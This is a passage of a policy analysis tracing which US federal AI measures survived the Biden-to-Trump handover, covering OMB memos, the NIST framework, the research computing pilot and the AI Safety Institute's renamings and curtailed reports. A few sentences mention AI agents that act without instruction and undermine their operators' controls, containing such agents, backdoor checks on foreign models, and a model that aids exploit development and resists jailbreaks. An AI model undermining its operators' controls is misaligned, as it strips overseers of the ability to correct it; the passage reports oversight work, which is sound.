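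Other tasks depended on earlier ones, and the later steps were due close to the handover or after it. For AI-generated content, Commerce had 240 days to report on techniques such as watermarking, then 180 days to write guidance. OMB then had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label their official content so that the public could trust it. If each step had taken the full time allowed, the last would have been due in June 2025.

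For critical infrastructure, the order's final steps would have gone further, towards binding rules. Homeland Security had 180 days to work AI risk guidance into its safety guidelines for operators. White House officials then had 240 days to coordinate steps towards making some or all of those guidelines mandatory. If both steps took the full time allowed, the second deadline fell in late December 2024, about four weeks before Trump took office. Agencies would have needed considerably longer to turn the guidelines into regulations, so the revocation removed the presidential push for binding rules just as that work was due to begin.

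Synthetic DNA screening shows that guidance can still depend on later support after it is finished. Biden wanted companies that make custom DNA to check their customers and look for dangerous sequences. The White House science office published a screening framework in April 2024, and agencies that fund biological research were supposed to require grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed it. Homeland Security also had to test the screening systems and report on them every year. In May 2025, Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the framework. He kept screening as a policy goal, but suppliers and researchers could no longer assume that the 2024 version would last.

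The order also started a drive to recruit AI specialists into government, and the results depended on whether the recruits kept their jobs.

Most of the order's tasks were short, and many were complete, so counting tasks makes the revocation look less important than it was. The government could not learn about a model trained in 2026 from a survey it had sent in January 2024, and an annual risk assessment loses most of its value if nobody repeats it.

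### The reasons for and against revoking it

The Republican Party had promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal the order, saying it held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. Both objections refer to parts of the order. Biden required AI policy to be consistent with "advancing equity and civil rights", and he cited his own 2023 order on racial equity, which Trump revoked on the same day as Executive Order 14110. Biden also wanted unions to have a say in how employers used AI.

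But the objection about ideology hardly applies to the developer reports, because the section on them concerns weapons, cyberattacks and model security and does not mention equity. Ideology also does not explain the treatment of the cloud rule, since Trump had ordered the basic identity checks himself.

Objections about the burden on innovation are more relevant to those provisions. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* to using computing thresholds to decide which companies had to report. Computing power is a rough measure of danger, and Biden's order reflected this by setting the threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than the general one.

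The estimated cost was small, but critics could reasonably assume it would grow. Commerce expected more companies to cross the thresholds as the technology advanced, although it could raise the thresholds. Biden had also asked officials to consider making infrastructure guidelines mandatory, so opponents had grounds to see the order as the first stage of wider regulation.

The case for keeping the reports rested mainly on national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that proposed the rule, presented it as a way to strengthen both defence and American technological leadership. In the rule's text, Commerce argued that military suppliers would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know who was building them, how reliable they were and how well developers protected them. Commerce also wanted warning of dangerous abilities that a foreign adversary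 or terrorist group might exploit.

Commerce probably explained these defence reasons at length because its legal authority depended on them. A court might have asked whether a law about the capacity of American industry covered the results of a company's safety tests. No court had to decide this for the permanent rule, because Commerce never finalised it.

Trump could have addressed the most specific objections without revoking the whole order, for example by withdrawing the two Commerce proposals or raising the thresholds. A narrower change would have kept the infrastructure assessments, which placed duties mainly on agencies. But it would have left in force a prominent Biden order that Republicans had promised to repeal.

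The table sets out what happened to the main provisions and why.

| Provision | Fate after 20 January 2025 | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports under the Defense Production Act | One survey complete; quarterly reports never began; the rule was still pending on the spring 2025 agenda | Revocation ended Commerce's duty to ask, and the regulation was unfinished |
| Cloud providers' reports on foreign AI training | Never took effect | Revocation removed the instruction and the delegated powers before the rule was final |
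| Identity checks by foreign cloud resellers | Never took effect | The same |
| Identity checks on direct foreign cloud customers | Not in force, but Trump's 2021 instruction survived | Slow rulemaking under both presidents |
| One-off reports and guidance | Finished documents remained usable | Agencies completed them before the handover |
| Yearly infrastructure risk assessments | Biden's instruction to repeat them lapsed | Revocation |
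| Government guidance on labelling official content | The instruction lapsed before the last possible deadline, in June 2025 | Revocation partway through a series of tasks |
| DNA screening framework | Trump ordered a revision or replacement in May 2025 | A new presidential order |
| National security memorandum on AI | Did not lapse with the order, but came under review | It was a separate presidential instruction |
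| OMB memorandum on agencies' use of AI | OMB replaced it in April 2025 and kept some protections | The new administration's change of policy |
| H-1B visa regulation | Took effect on 17 January 2025, and revocation did not affect it | Homeland Security finished it in time, under immigration law |

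## Which US measures lasted through three administrations?

OMB's memorandum on how agencies use AI is one of several measures that lasted from Trump's first term through Biden's and into Trump's second. The measures Trump started were most at risk of being cancelled after the January 2021 handover, because a president has little reason to cancel his own orders, while Biden's additions were most at risk after the handover in January 2025.

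### Two orders and three statutes

In Executive Order 13859 of February 2019, Trump told agencies to give AI priority in their research budgets, share more federal data and computing power with researchers, and train workers. He also told NIST to plan the government's part in setting technical standards. Biden left the order in place and it still appears to be in force, although most of its deadlines fell in 2019 and 2020, so it now requires little. Its aims have lasted better than its specific requirements. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, count American involvement in global standard-setting among the largest areas of continuity across the three administrations.

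In Executive Order 13960, issued in December 2020, Trump set out nine principles for the government's own use of AI, including accuracy, transparency and regular monitoring. He told agencies to list their uses of AI and told OMB to write policies for applying the principles. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) reports that neither Biden nor Trump, in his second term, has rescinded the order. Under Biden, agencies published their first inventories, named responsible officials and wrote compliance plans.

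Congress passed three AI statutes in the same period. Each had sponsors from both parties and passed as part of a much larger spending or defence bill.

- The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, with public input, and to address bias and unintended consequences. Agencies must then publish plans for following the guidance.
- The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 set up a White House office to coordinate AI research, asked NIST for a voluntary framework on AI risk, and created a task force to plan a shared computing resource for researchers. It became law in January 2021, when Congress overrode Trump's veto of the defence bill that contained it. His objections to the bill had nothing to do with AI.
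- The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 repeated the instruction to OMB, told it to draw on the principles in Trump's 2020 order, and made the inventories a statutory duty for five years.

OMB still cited the first and third of these as its authority in 2025. The National AI Initiative Act set its programme to run for ten years, until the start of 2031.

These laws were slow to affect agencies. The AI in Government Act gave OMB 270 days to issue guidance, but OMB took more than three years. It published a draft on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his AI order. Friedler and Selbst infer from the timing that OMB was already writing the draft before the order, so the order was not the only cause. The act remained law through a change of president before OMB issued the guidance it required.

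### How OMB rewrote its memo

OMB's final guidance, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is usually called M-24-10. In January 2025, Trump ordered a revision within 60 days. OMB published the replacement, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, on 3 April, ten days late. OMB cut the text from about 14,700 words to 9,700 but reused much of the wording, including the definition of AI.

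| Subject | M-24-10 (Biden) | M-25-21 (Trump) | Did a statute require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | Every agency must name one | The same | No, it came from Executive Order 14110 |
| AI governance board | Large agencies, meeting at least twice a year | Large agencies, with no minimum number of meetings | No |
| Public inventory of AI uses | Yearly | Yearly | Yes, the Advancing American AI Act |
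| Compliance plans | Every two years until 2036 | The same | Yes, the AI in Government Act |
| Uses under stricter rules | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" | A single "high-impact" category | No |
| Testing, impact assessment and monitoring | Required | Required | Only guidance on bias and unintended consequences |
| Notice to people whom a decision harms, and a way to opt out | Required for rights-impacting uses | Dropped | No |
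| Human review and appeal | Required for rights-impacting uses, with exceptions | Required for high-impact uses, "when appropriate" | No |
| Waivers | Chief AI officer may grant them | The same | No |
| Deadline for risky uses | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 | No |

Under M-25-21, a use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it and write an assessment of its purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, and stop using it if it does not meet the requirements.

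These practices have two main exceptions. A chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical work. The officer must review the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Small, short pilot projects are also exempt if the chief AI officer approves them.

OMB also narrowed the list of uses that agencies must presume to be risky. It removed election infrastructure and many uses in education, such as detecting cheating and influencing admissions. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) notes that the new list also omits copying a person's likeness without consent. An AI system used in education can still qualify as high-impact, but the agency must now decide that itself.

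The treatment of discrimination changed most. OMB removed the words "equity" and "bias" from the memo, although the AI in Government Act requires it to address bias. In 2024 it had told agencies to reduce harmful bias even where that bias was legal. In 2025 it asked them to look for adverse effects, including possible violations of civil rights law, and to "implement appropriate mitigations". Friedler and Selbst argue that OMB could not drop civil rights, because the statute and Trump's 2020 order both mention them, but that the new wording lets officials claim compliance without doing much. Friedler helped write the Biden memo, so she is not a neutral judge of its replacement, but the two memos support her on this point. The statute kept the subject in the memo but did little to keep the rules strong.

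Chief AI officers are the clearest case of a measure that survived without a statute. OMB created the post across government to carry out Biden's AI order, and at least 57 agencies had filled it by July 2024, according to Brookings. After Trump revoked that order, OMB kept the post and cited his orders of 2020 and January 2025 as its basis instead. However, it mildly redirected the job. The officers' duties under Biden included promoting equity in how agencies governed AI, while their first task under Trump is to "champion" their agency's AI goals.

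The administration presented the new memo as a way to speed up adoption. When the White House (2025) announced it, Greg Barbaccia of OMB's technology office blamed the delays largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". OMB nevertheless left most of the existing procedures in place.

Friedler and Selbst attribute this to the needs of a large organisation. Agencies reported more than 2,000 uses of AI in 2024, from detecting invasive bullfrogs to assessing veterans' risk of suicide. OMB cannot write a rule for each use, and nine broad principles are not specific enough to guide an official's decisions. Any president who wants agencies to use AI therefore needs a document with steps specific enough to check and general enough to fit every agency.

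They also credit continuity of staff. Lynne Parker, who presented M-25-21 as deputy head of the White House science office, had worked on AI policy there in Trump's first term and had directed the National AI Initiative Office under Biden. Rewriting the memo from scratch would also have meant repeating a lot of work, including public consultation. These reasons explain well why OMB kept a similar structure, but less well why it kept the rule that agencies must shut down systems that do not comply, since it could have written a workable memo without that rule.

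### Have agencies followed the rules?

The first deadline fell on 1 December 2024, seven weeks before Trump took office. Mintz's *OMB Issues Guidance to Federal Agencies on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that by then an agency had to meet the minimum practices, stop using the AI, or have a waiver or an extension of up to a year. Four months after that deadline, M-25-21 kept the obligation under the new administration but gave agencies another year to comply, which moved the deadline back by sixteen months.

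Compliance was mixed when the new deadline arrived. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply for its article *OMB's AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies*. The Labor Department, NASA, Veterans Affairs, the State Department, the General Services Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency had met the requirements. Other agencies were still finishing the work or had reclassified some of their systems, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. These results show whether agencies completed the required steps, but not how good their tests were.

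An agency that reclassifies a system as not high-impact no longer has to apply the minimum practices to it. FedScoop reported that the Energy Department reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in April 2026. That may have been a fair correction, since an office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. But an agency could also easily use reclassification to avoid the rules. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses.

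Agencies also differ in how strictly they apply the memo, so two agencies that both follow it can give the public quite different levels of protection. FedScoop reported that the compliance plans agencies published in 2025 varied widely in their approach to high-impact uses. The National Archives, for example, said it would grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", as the National Law Review noted. The Federation of American Scientists describes M-25-21 as similar to Biden's memo but more flexible and more dependent on each agency.

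The inventories have been steadier, although their legal basis has changed. The government's instructions for the 2023 inventory named Executive Order 13960 in their title, and those for 2024 named Biden's AI order. After Trump revoked Biden's order, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) relied on the Advancing American AI Act, Executive Order 13960 and M-25-21. Agencies must still list every high-impact use individually.

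One gap also lasted from Biden to Trump, as neither memo applies its risk rules to federal grants, even though states, universities and local bodies spend grant money on AI. Advocacy groups had asked OMB to include grants in the 2024 rules, but it did not. In *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) examined 40,514 notices of grant opportunities from 2009 to 2024 and found 407 opportunities that funded AI or encouraged applicants to use it, but only nine grant programmes with conditions or judging criteria specific to AI.

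### The NIST framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides AI risk management into four functions: govern (set up responsibilities), map (work out where a system could cause harm), measure (assess those risks) and manage (decide what to do about them). Biden's AI order relied on the framework in several places, but revoking the order did not affect it, because NIST had written it at Congress's request under the National AI Initiative Act.

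The framework is also voluntary, and NIST states that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance". As Friedler and Selbst point out, an organisation willing to accept a lot of risk can follow the framework and take few or no steps. A president who wanted to reduce the burden on companies would have gained little by withdrawing it.

Withdrawing NIST's guidance would also have caused problems for the companies and states that relied on it. Companies had used it to design their internal controls, and the AI laws that Colorado passed in 2024 and Texas in 2025 let companies cite compliance with it in their defence. This resembles the policy feedback that Foster and Patashnik describe.

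The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST edit the framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The 2020 statute does not prevent this, because Congress asked for a voluntary framework that NIST would update periodically and left most of the content to the agency. As with OMB's memo, the framework will probably survive without the parts most closely associated with Biden's priorities.

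### The research computing pilot

The National AI Research Resource is a plan to give university researchers the computing power, data and models that usually only large companies can afford. The task force that Congress created in the 2020 act estimated in January 2023 that the full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Biden's AI order then required NSF to start a pilot, which it did in January 2024 with resources from other agencies and technology companies.

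The pilot had a weaker legal position than the NIST framework. Congress had asked for a plan, but by mid-2025 it had not passed a law to establish the resource permanently, and Trump had revoked the order that launched the pilot. His administration still continued the pilot. The AI Action Plan called for a "lean and sustainable" way to run the resource, and NSF invited proposals for an operations centre. Academic access to computing fits Trump's aim of outcompeting other countries in AI, and donated resources kept the pilot cheap. It is less clear whether his administration would have kept the $2.6 billion version.

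### Which explanation fits?

These measures may have survived because they were based in statute, had support from both parties from the start, were useful to the new government, or cost little. All four explanations apply to the NIST framework, so it does not help to choose between them. The inventories help only slightly more, because they are cheap, they show OMB where agencies are using AI, and both a Trump order and a bipartisan statute require them.

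Chief AI officers and the research pilot are more informative because both outlived the revocation of the Biden order that created them, though no statute required either. Measures could therefore survive without a statute. Having one also did not guarantee full effect, as the late OMB guidance and the missing word "bias" show. The statute's clearest contribution was requiring OMB to have some guidance, so the office had to replace Biden's memo rather than simply cancel it.

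Measures also did not need bipartisan origins to last. A Democratic president, acting alone, created the chief AI officer roles, and a Republican president issued Executive Order 13960 a month after losing an election. Biden kept that order for almost two years before Congress wrote its principles into law. The research pilot is weaker evidence because its planning began with a statute that both parties supported.

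Low cost explains some of what OMB kept. An agency can give the title of chief AI officer to someone it already employs, and can extend an existing appeals process to decisions made with AI. But OMB kept human review and dropped the requirement to tell people that AI contributed to a decision against them, even though telling them would often cost less than having an official reconsider the decision. Biden's reporting duty for AI developers was also cheap, but the revocation of his executive order ended the instruction to impose it.

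The remaining explanation, usefulness, fits the most cases, but it is also the easiest to apply with hindsight, because almost anything that survives can look useful afterwards. Some of the evidence does come from before the decisions. Trump's order of January 2025 committed the government to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", as quoted in Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025), and he had already revoked Biden's orders on racial equity. Someone who knew this could have predicted that OMB would keep what helped agencies adopt AI and remove the language about equity, but probably not that it would keep the appeals process or the duty to shut down systems that fail the requirements.

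The inventories may provide a better test in early 2028, when the five-year duty in the Advancing American AI Act expires. Trump will still be president, and his 2020 order will still require the inventories unless he revokes it. If Congress does not renew the duty and agencies still publish complete lists, it will be hard to argue that the inventories depended on the statute.

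## What became of the US AI Safety Institute?

The US AI Safety Institute had weaker legal protection than most of the measures that survived three administrations. No statute required the Commerce Department to set it up in November 2023, and Biden's AI order did not name it. Revoking the order therefore did not abolish the institute, but a Commerce Secretary would not have needed Congress to repeal a law in order to close it.

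### Three names in three years

In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, that gave it access to their new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart then tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a machine-written wiki, lists this as the first joint evaluation by the two governments.

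The institute expected changes once Trump returned to office, and it had no part in an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the institute would be renamed within days. One of its sources said an early draft of the press release left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged, including its international work. On 3 June, Lutnick instead announced the name CAISI, which dropped the word "safety".

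The institute also ran a consortium, established in 2024, through which outside organisations contributed to its work. The consortium carried over in 2025 with more than 280 members, according to *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)* on Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and said it would focus on "AI innovation and adoption", with six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI. Its safety work continued, though, and by the autumn NIST was setting up a Task Group 8 on how to monitor and contain AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction), according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

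The centre's third name, CAISSI, followed Trump's order on vocabulary, and news agencies were using it by 12 October 2026. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last modified on 30 September 2026, now uses the new term throughout its summary. The consortium became the NIST SI Consortium.

### How the mission changed

When Commerce announced the institute in 2023, it listed three kinds of work: standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models; standards for authenticating AI-generated content; and testing environments where researchers could study AI's risks and known effects. The department's June 2025 *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* sets out a longer mission that focuses more on foreign competition. The table compares both versions with the mission NIST now publishes.

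| Task | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 | CAISSI, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | Yes | Yes, with unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security | Same |
| Voluntary agreements with developers | Yes | Yes, and with outside evaluators | Same |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Yes | Yes, as examples of "demonstrable risks" | Same |
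| Guidelines and voluntary standards | Yes | Yes, with an emphasis on security | Same |
| Authenticating AI-generated content | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Examining adversaries' models for backdoors and foreign influence | Not listed | Added | Same |
| Work with foreign governments | Cooperation on testing and safety research | Guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology | Same |

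The change of government explains almost all the differences. NIST barely changed the wording between 2025 and 2026. It replaced "AI" with "SI" and removed two references to its own Information Technology Laboratory, so the centre is now described as working with "NIST staff".

The institute's agreements and guidance were voluntary, and remained so under the new name. It therefore never had the power to limit innovators, although Lutnick said in June 2025 that they would "no longer be limited by these standards". The practical change was that the centre lost an explicit role in authenticating content and gained one in assessing how far foreign models had advanced, who was adopting them and whether they contained hidden malicious behaviour.

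In October 2026, sixteen months after "safety" was removed from its name, the centre published guidance on AI agents that act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls. The guidance addresses a central concern of AI safety research, although the phrase "demonstrable risks" might suggest that the centre would leave aside more speculative dangers, such as AI systems escaping human control.

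### What it produced before and after

The institute had about fourteen months under Biden and spent much of that time hiring and setting up. Its main results were the two agreements with developers and its joint testing with the UK. The Trump-era centre has had longer, so a simple count of results would favour it, but the work clearly continued after the handover.

It continued to work with the UK institute and signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit. It also helps evaluate models for USAi, a platform shared by federal agencies, under an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government. This connects it to government purchasing, where test results could affect which models officials use.

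Its most visible new work has been on Chinese models. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) three months later. The centre judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model whose weights anyone can download when Z.ai released it on 16 June. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cyber tasks it was close to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier.

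The assessment also covered GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model would help an agent develop ways to exploit software flaws, and it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison. But it appeared to resist jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) better than other Chinese open-weight models. The centre cautioned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust.

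These are the kinds of tests an AI safety institute would run. Under the new mission, they also served as evidence about the state of competition with China.

The centre's work with American developers has produced fewer public results. In May 2026 the centre announced plans to work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. White House officials then told it to remove the announcement, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a republished Wall Street Journal story. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 analysis, noted that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their newest models credited the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and mentioned none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some and reported them privately.

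### The halt to public reports

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on government testing of advanced models. The following week, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Testing continued internally. The same people said some officials were annoyed because the order seemed to task a new group with work that CAISI was already doing.

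The centre continued to publish some work, so the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) was too broad in reporting on 8 November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". The GLM-5.2 assessment appeared on 17 July, more than a month after the reported instruction. In October the centre issued guidance on AI agents jointly with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists ten voluntary practices, including shutting down undesired behaviour, confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government.

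Neither publication assesses a new American model, so the evidence fits a narrower restriction, under which the centre could still publish general guidance and at least one report on a Chinese competitor. Officials have not publicly explained what the centre may publish. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. In late November, NIST's page for the centre still featured the July assessment under "News and Updates".

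Before the restriction, CAISI, as a civilian body, could share its findings with outside researchers, who could check its methods and build on them. Other parts of government could not easily replace this, because security agencies publish far less. If only officials see the results of the centre's model tests, the government may be better informed, but customers and other developers learn nothing from them.

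### A move towards the White House

The centre's reporting line changed as well. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an account from the news website The Information that, around April, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, to help manage the centre. According to the same account, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. The Associated Press, citing two former officials, later described a looser arrangement in which the centre's officials "were asked to informally report" to a White House office. The centre remains formally part of NIST.

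Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should make policy on such powerful technology. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, objected that the administration was treating model safety as a security matter requiring secrecy, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

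Supporters of the move reply that an independent centre had little influence. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with Commerce showed that its leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made decisions on AI. Others told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

Events earlier in 2026 partly support this reply. Transformer reported that CAISI had only a peripheral role when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and when it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The centre appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and its head was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities. But the decision resulted from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and even a technically sound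 test has limited value if the people deciding never consider it.

However, access through individual officials can disappear quickly. In November, Trump replaced Cairncross, one of the two men the centre's staff were to report to. His successor is Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer at the Defense Department, according to *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, another Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. The critics' concern also applies even if nobody changes a result, because an official can give the public a misleading picture of the risks just by choosing which results to publish. The administration had already stopped most reports before it planned the move.

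Private auditors may take over part of the centre's public role. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that on 3 December the companies that had signed Trump's September accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety. They also aimed to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. But a company can restrict what its auditor sees, or end the contract. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role would be left for government testing if companies were setting up their own evaluations.

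### Why Trump's administration kept it

Lutnick explained his reasoning at an awards ceremony a week before the first renaming. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him asking, "Has someone checked out this model? Is this a safe model?" He wanted companies to have somewhere to go with such questions and promised that the government would not regulate the answer. The institute already offered this service, so he could get what he wanted by changing its name and priorities.

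Developers also wanted to keep CAISI. When the White House restricted the centre's public work in 2026, OpenAI and other companies argued to officials that it was important and should keep its power. OpenAI also asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding. Besides safety, the companies probably supported CAISI because it was convenient to deal with. It has technical expertise but no authority to block a release, while they had reason to fear that security officials would delay their products.

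The institute had support from both parties in Congress. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, credited lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public with preserving its core mission in 2025. MacKenzie wrote for an advocacy group that favours such oversight, so this is partly a claim of success for the group's own cause. But the House science committee later voted unanimously to establish the centre in law, which suggests that the support was real.

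The centre's national security work gave the new administration its own reason to keep it. Trump's officials wanted to know what Chinese models could do, and the institute's staff already knew how to test models. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned the centre more tasks, including the work on AI incidents that led to the October guidance.

All of these reasons concern the institute's usefulness, and most would have applied under its original name. That name was a liability because Republicans associated "AI safety" with Biden. Changing it let the administration claim a break with his policy while keeping most of the institute's work.

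### Does this count as survival?

No one abolished the institute, and it has continued its testing and its relationships with developers from the Biden years. Its purpose has changed twice, and the changes had different causes.

The change of government led to the institute's redirection in June 2025. The new government renamed it, added competition with foreign countries to its mission and reversed its attitude to foreign regulation. The public could still read its assessments. If nothing more had happened, the institute would be a good example of a measure that survived a change of party with modest losses.

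The second redirection, in 2026, did more damage to the centre's public role, although its written mission stayed almost the same. The same administration that had already redesigned the centre to suit itself now restricted its reports and changed its reporting line. The immediate cause was the arrival of models such as Mythos, which could carry out cyberattacks and made security officials want more control over testing. A Democratic administration might also have made some of this work secret, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole decline to the change of president.

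By the definition of durability used here, the centre has kept part of its purpose, and it never had much legal force. Its practical effect is the hardest to judge, because secret test results might influence officials in ways that outsiders cannot see. Since the testing has continued, a later government could lift the restriction on publishing with a simple instruction, which would be much quicker than rebuilding an abolished institute.

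### The bills to give it a statute

The main bill to put the centre into law, from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has support from both parties. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year for the fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the maximum that Congress provided for 2026. An authorisation only sets a ceiling, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

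Obernolte called the funding in his own bill "insufficient". He proposed raising it to $100 million and removing a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also favoured more money but did not want the funding question to endanger the bill.

The bill had not reached the House floor by 17 September, when Obernolte said that he hoped for a vote in December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the bill belongs to a package that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, first released as a single draft and then split among committees. Obernolte suggested that the parts could be combined again for the vote. That might help the less popular parts, but it could hurt the bill for the centre, which nobody on the committee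 opposed. The original draft would also preempt state laws on how companies build AI models, so the bill's passage would then depend on one of the most disputed questions in AI policy.

A rival approach would leave the centre out of the most important testing. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Commerce would write the regulations, but developers would have to give the NSA access to their most powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model, extendable by another 30, and a company would generally have to follow its recommendations before deploying the model. The bill is with the House energy and commerce committee and the House intelligence committee.

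Obernolte's bill would protect the centre, but companies could still ignore its results. Gottheimer's would make testing compulsory but put it in an intelligence agency, which is less likely to publish what it finds. Securing the centre in statute would not be enough to restore its public reports unless Congress also required it to publish.

Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before the new Congress convenes in January, and their supporters would then have to reintroduce them.

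## Can a measure be undone by losing its staff?

A statute would keep the testing centre in existence, but the centre could still lose its staff. This can happen without a vote or a published order, and sometimes without anyone intending it.

### How a duty outlasts the people who perform it

Suppose an agency uses a high-impact AI system to help decide disability claims, and only three of its employees know how to do the testing and monitoring that OMB's current memo requires.

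1. Two of the three leave. The agency's duties stay exactly the same.
2. The third cannot both test new systems and monitor old ones, and the agency cannot quickly hire anyone else who can.
3. The agency finishes its assessment late, asks a reviewer who does not understand the tests to approve it, or stops monitoring the system.
4. The agency may still appear to comply, because it has a signed assessment. Outsiders learn of the problem only if the system fails visibly or an auditor examines the tests.

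A court can sometimes order an agency to perform a duty, but cannot supply the expertise needed to perform it well. Voluntary work, such as the centre's tests of new models, usually involves no duty that a court could enforce.

AI work is especially vulnerable to losing staff because few people can do it and companies pay them more than agencies can. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants more money for the testing centre, bases its cost estimates on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington. It expects senior researchers to need higher pay.

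Government AI teams are also new, so their staff are more likely to be on probation. Probation usually lasts for a federal employee's first year or two, when managers can dismiss them easily and they have few rights of appeal. Other staff have appointments that end on a fixed date. A government that wants to cut staff quickly will tend to start with these two groups, whatever their skills.

### Who joined and who remained

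Biden's AI order launched a recruitment drive called the National AI Talent Surge. In April 2024 the task force in charge reported in *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* that agencies had hired more than 150 people into "AI and AI-enabling roles". Applications to the hiring programmes involved had risen by an average of 288 per cent in the month after the order.

Government Executive's *Agencies get creative to recruit AI experts* (2024) reported that the total passed 200 by July, and Lawfare noted that the White House put it at 250 in October. The task force planned to hire more than 500 people between September 2024 and September 2025, but Trump took office less than halfway through that period. The official counts cover a broad category, so not every recruit was an AI specialist.

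The figure for how many remained is much less reliable. Angelica Quirarte, who helped recruit about 250 of them, estimated in April 2025 that roughly 10 per cent were still in the federal government, as Bennett reported in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*. That would be about 25 people. Quirarte had resigned 23 days into the new administration, so she could no longer check personnel records, and her estimate does not separate dismissals from resignations like her own. Other former officials also told Bennett that the administration had quickly pushed out most of the recruits, so the losses were probably heavy.

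### The dismissals at NIST and the end of 18F

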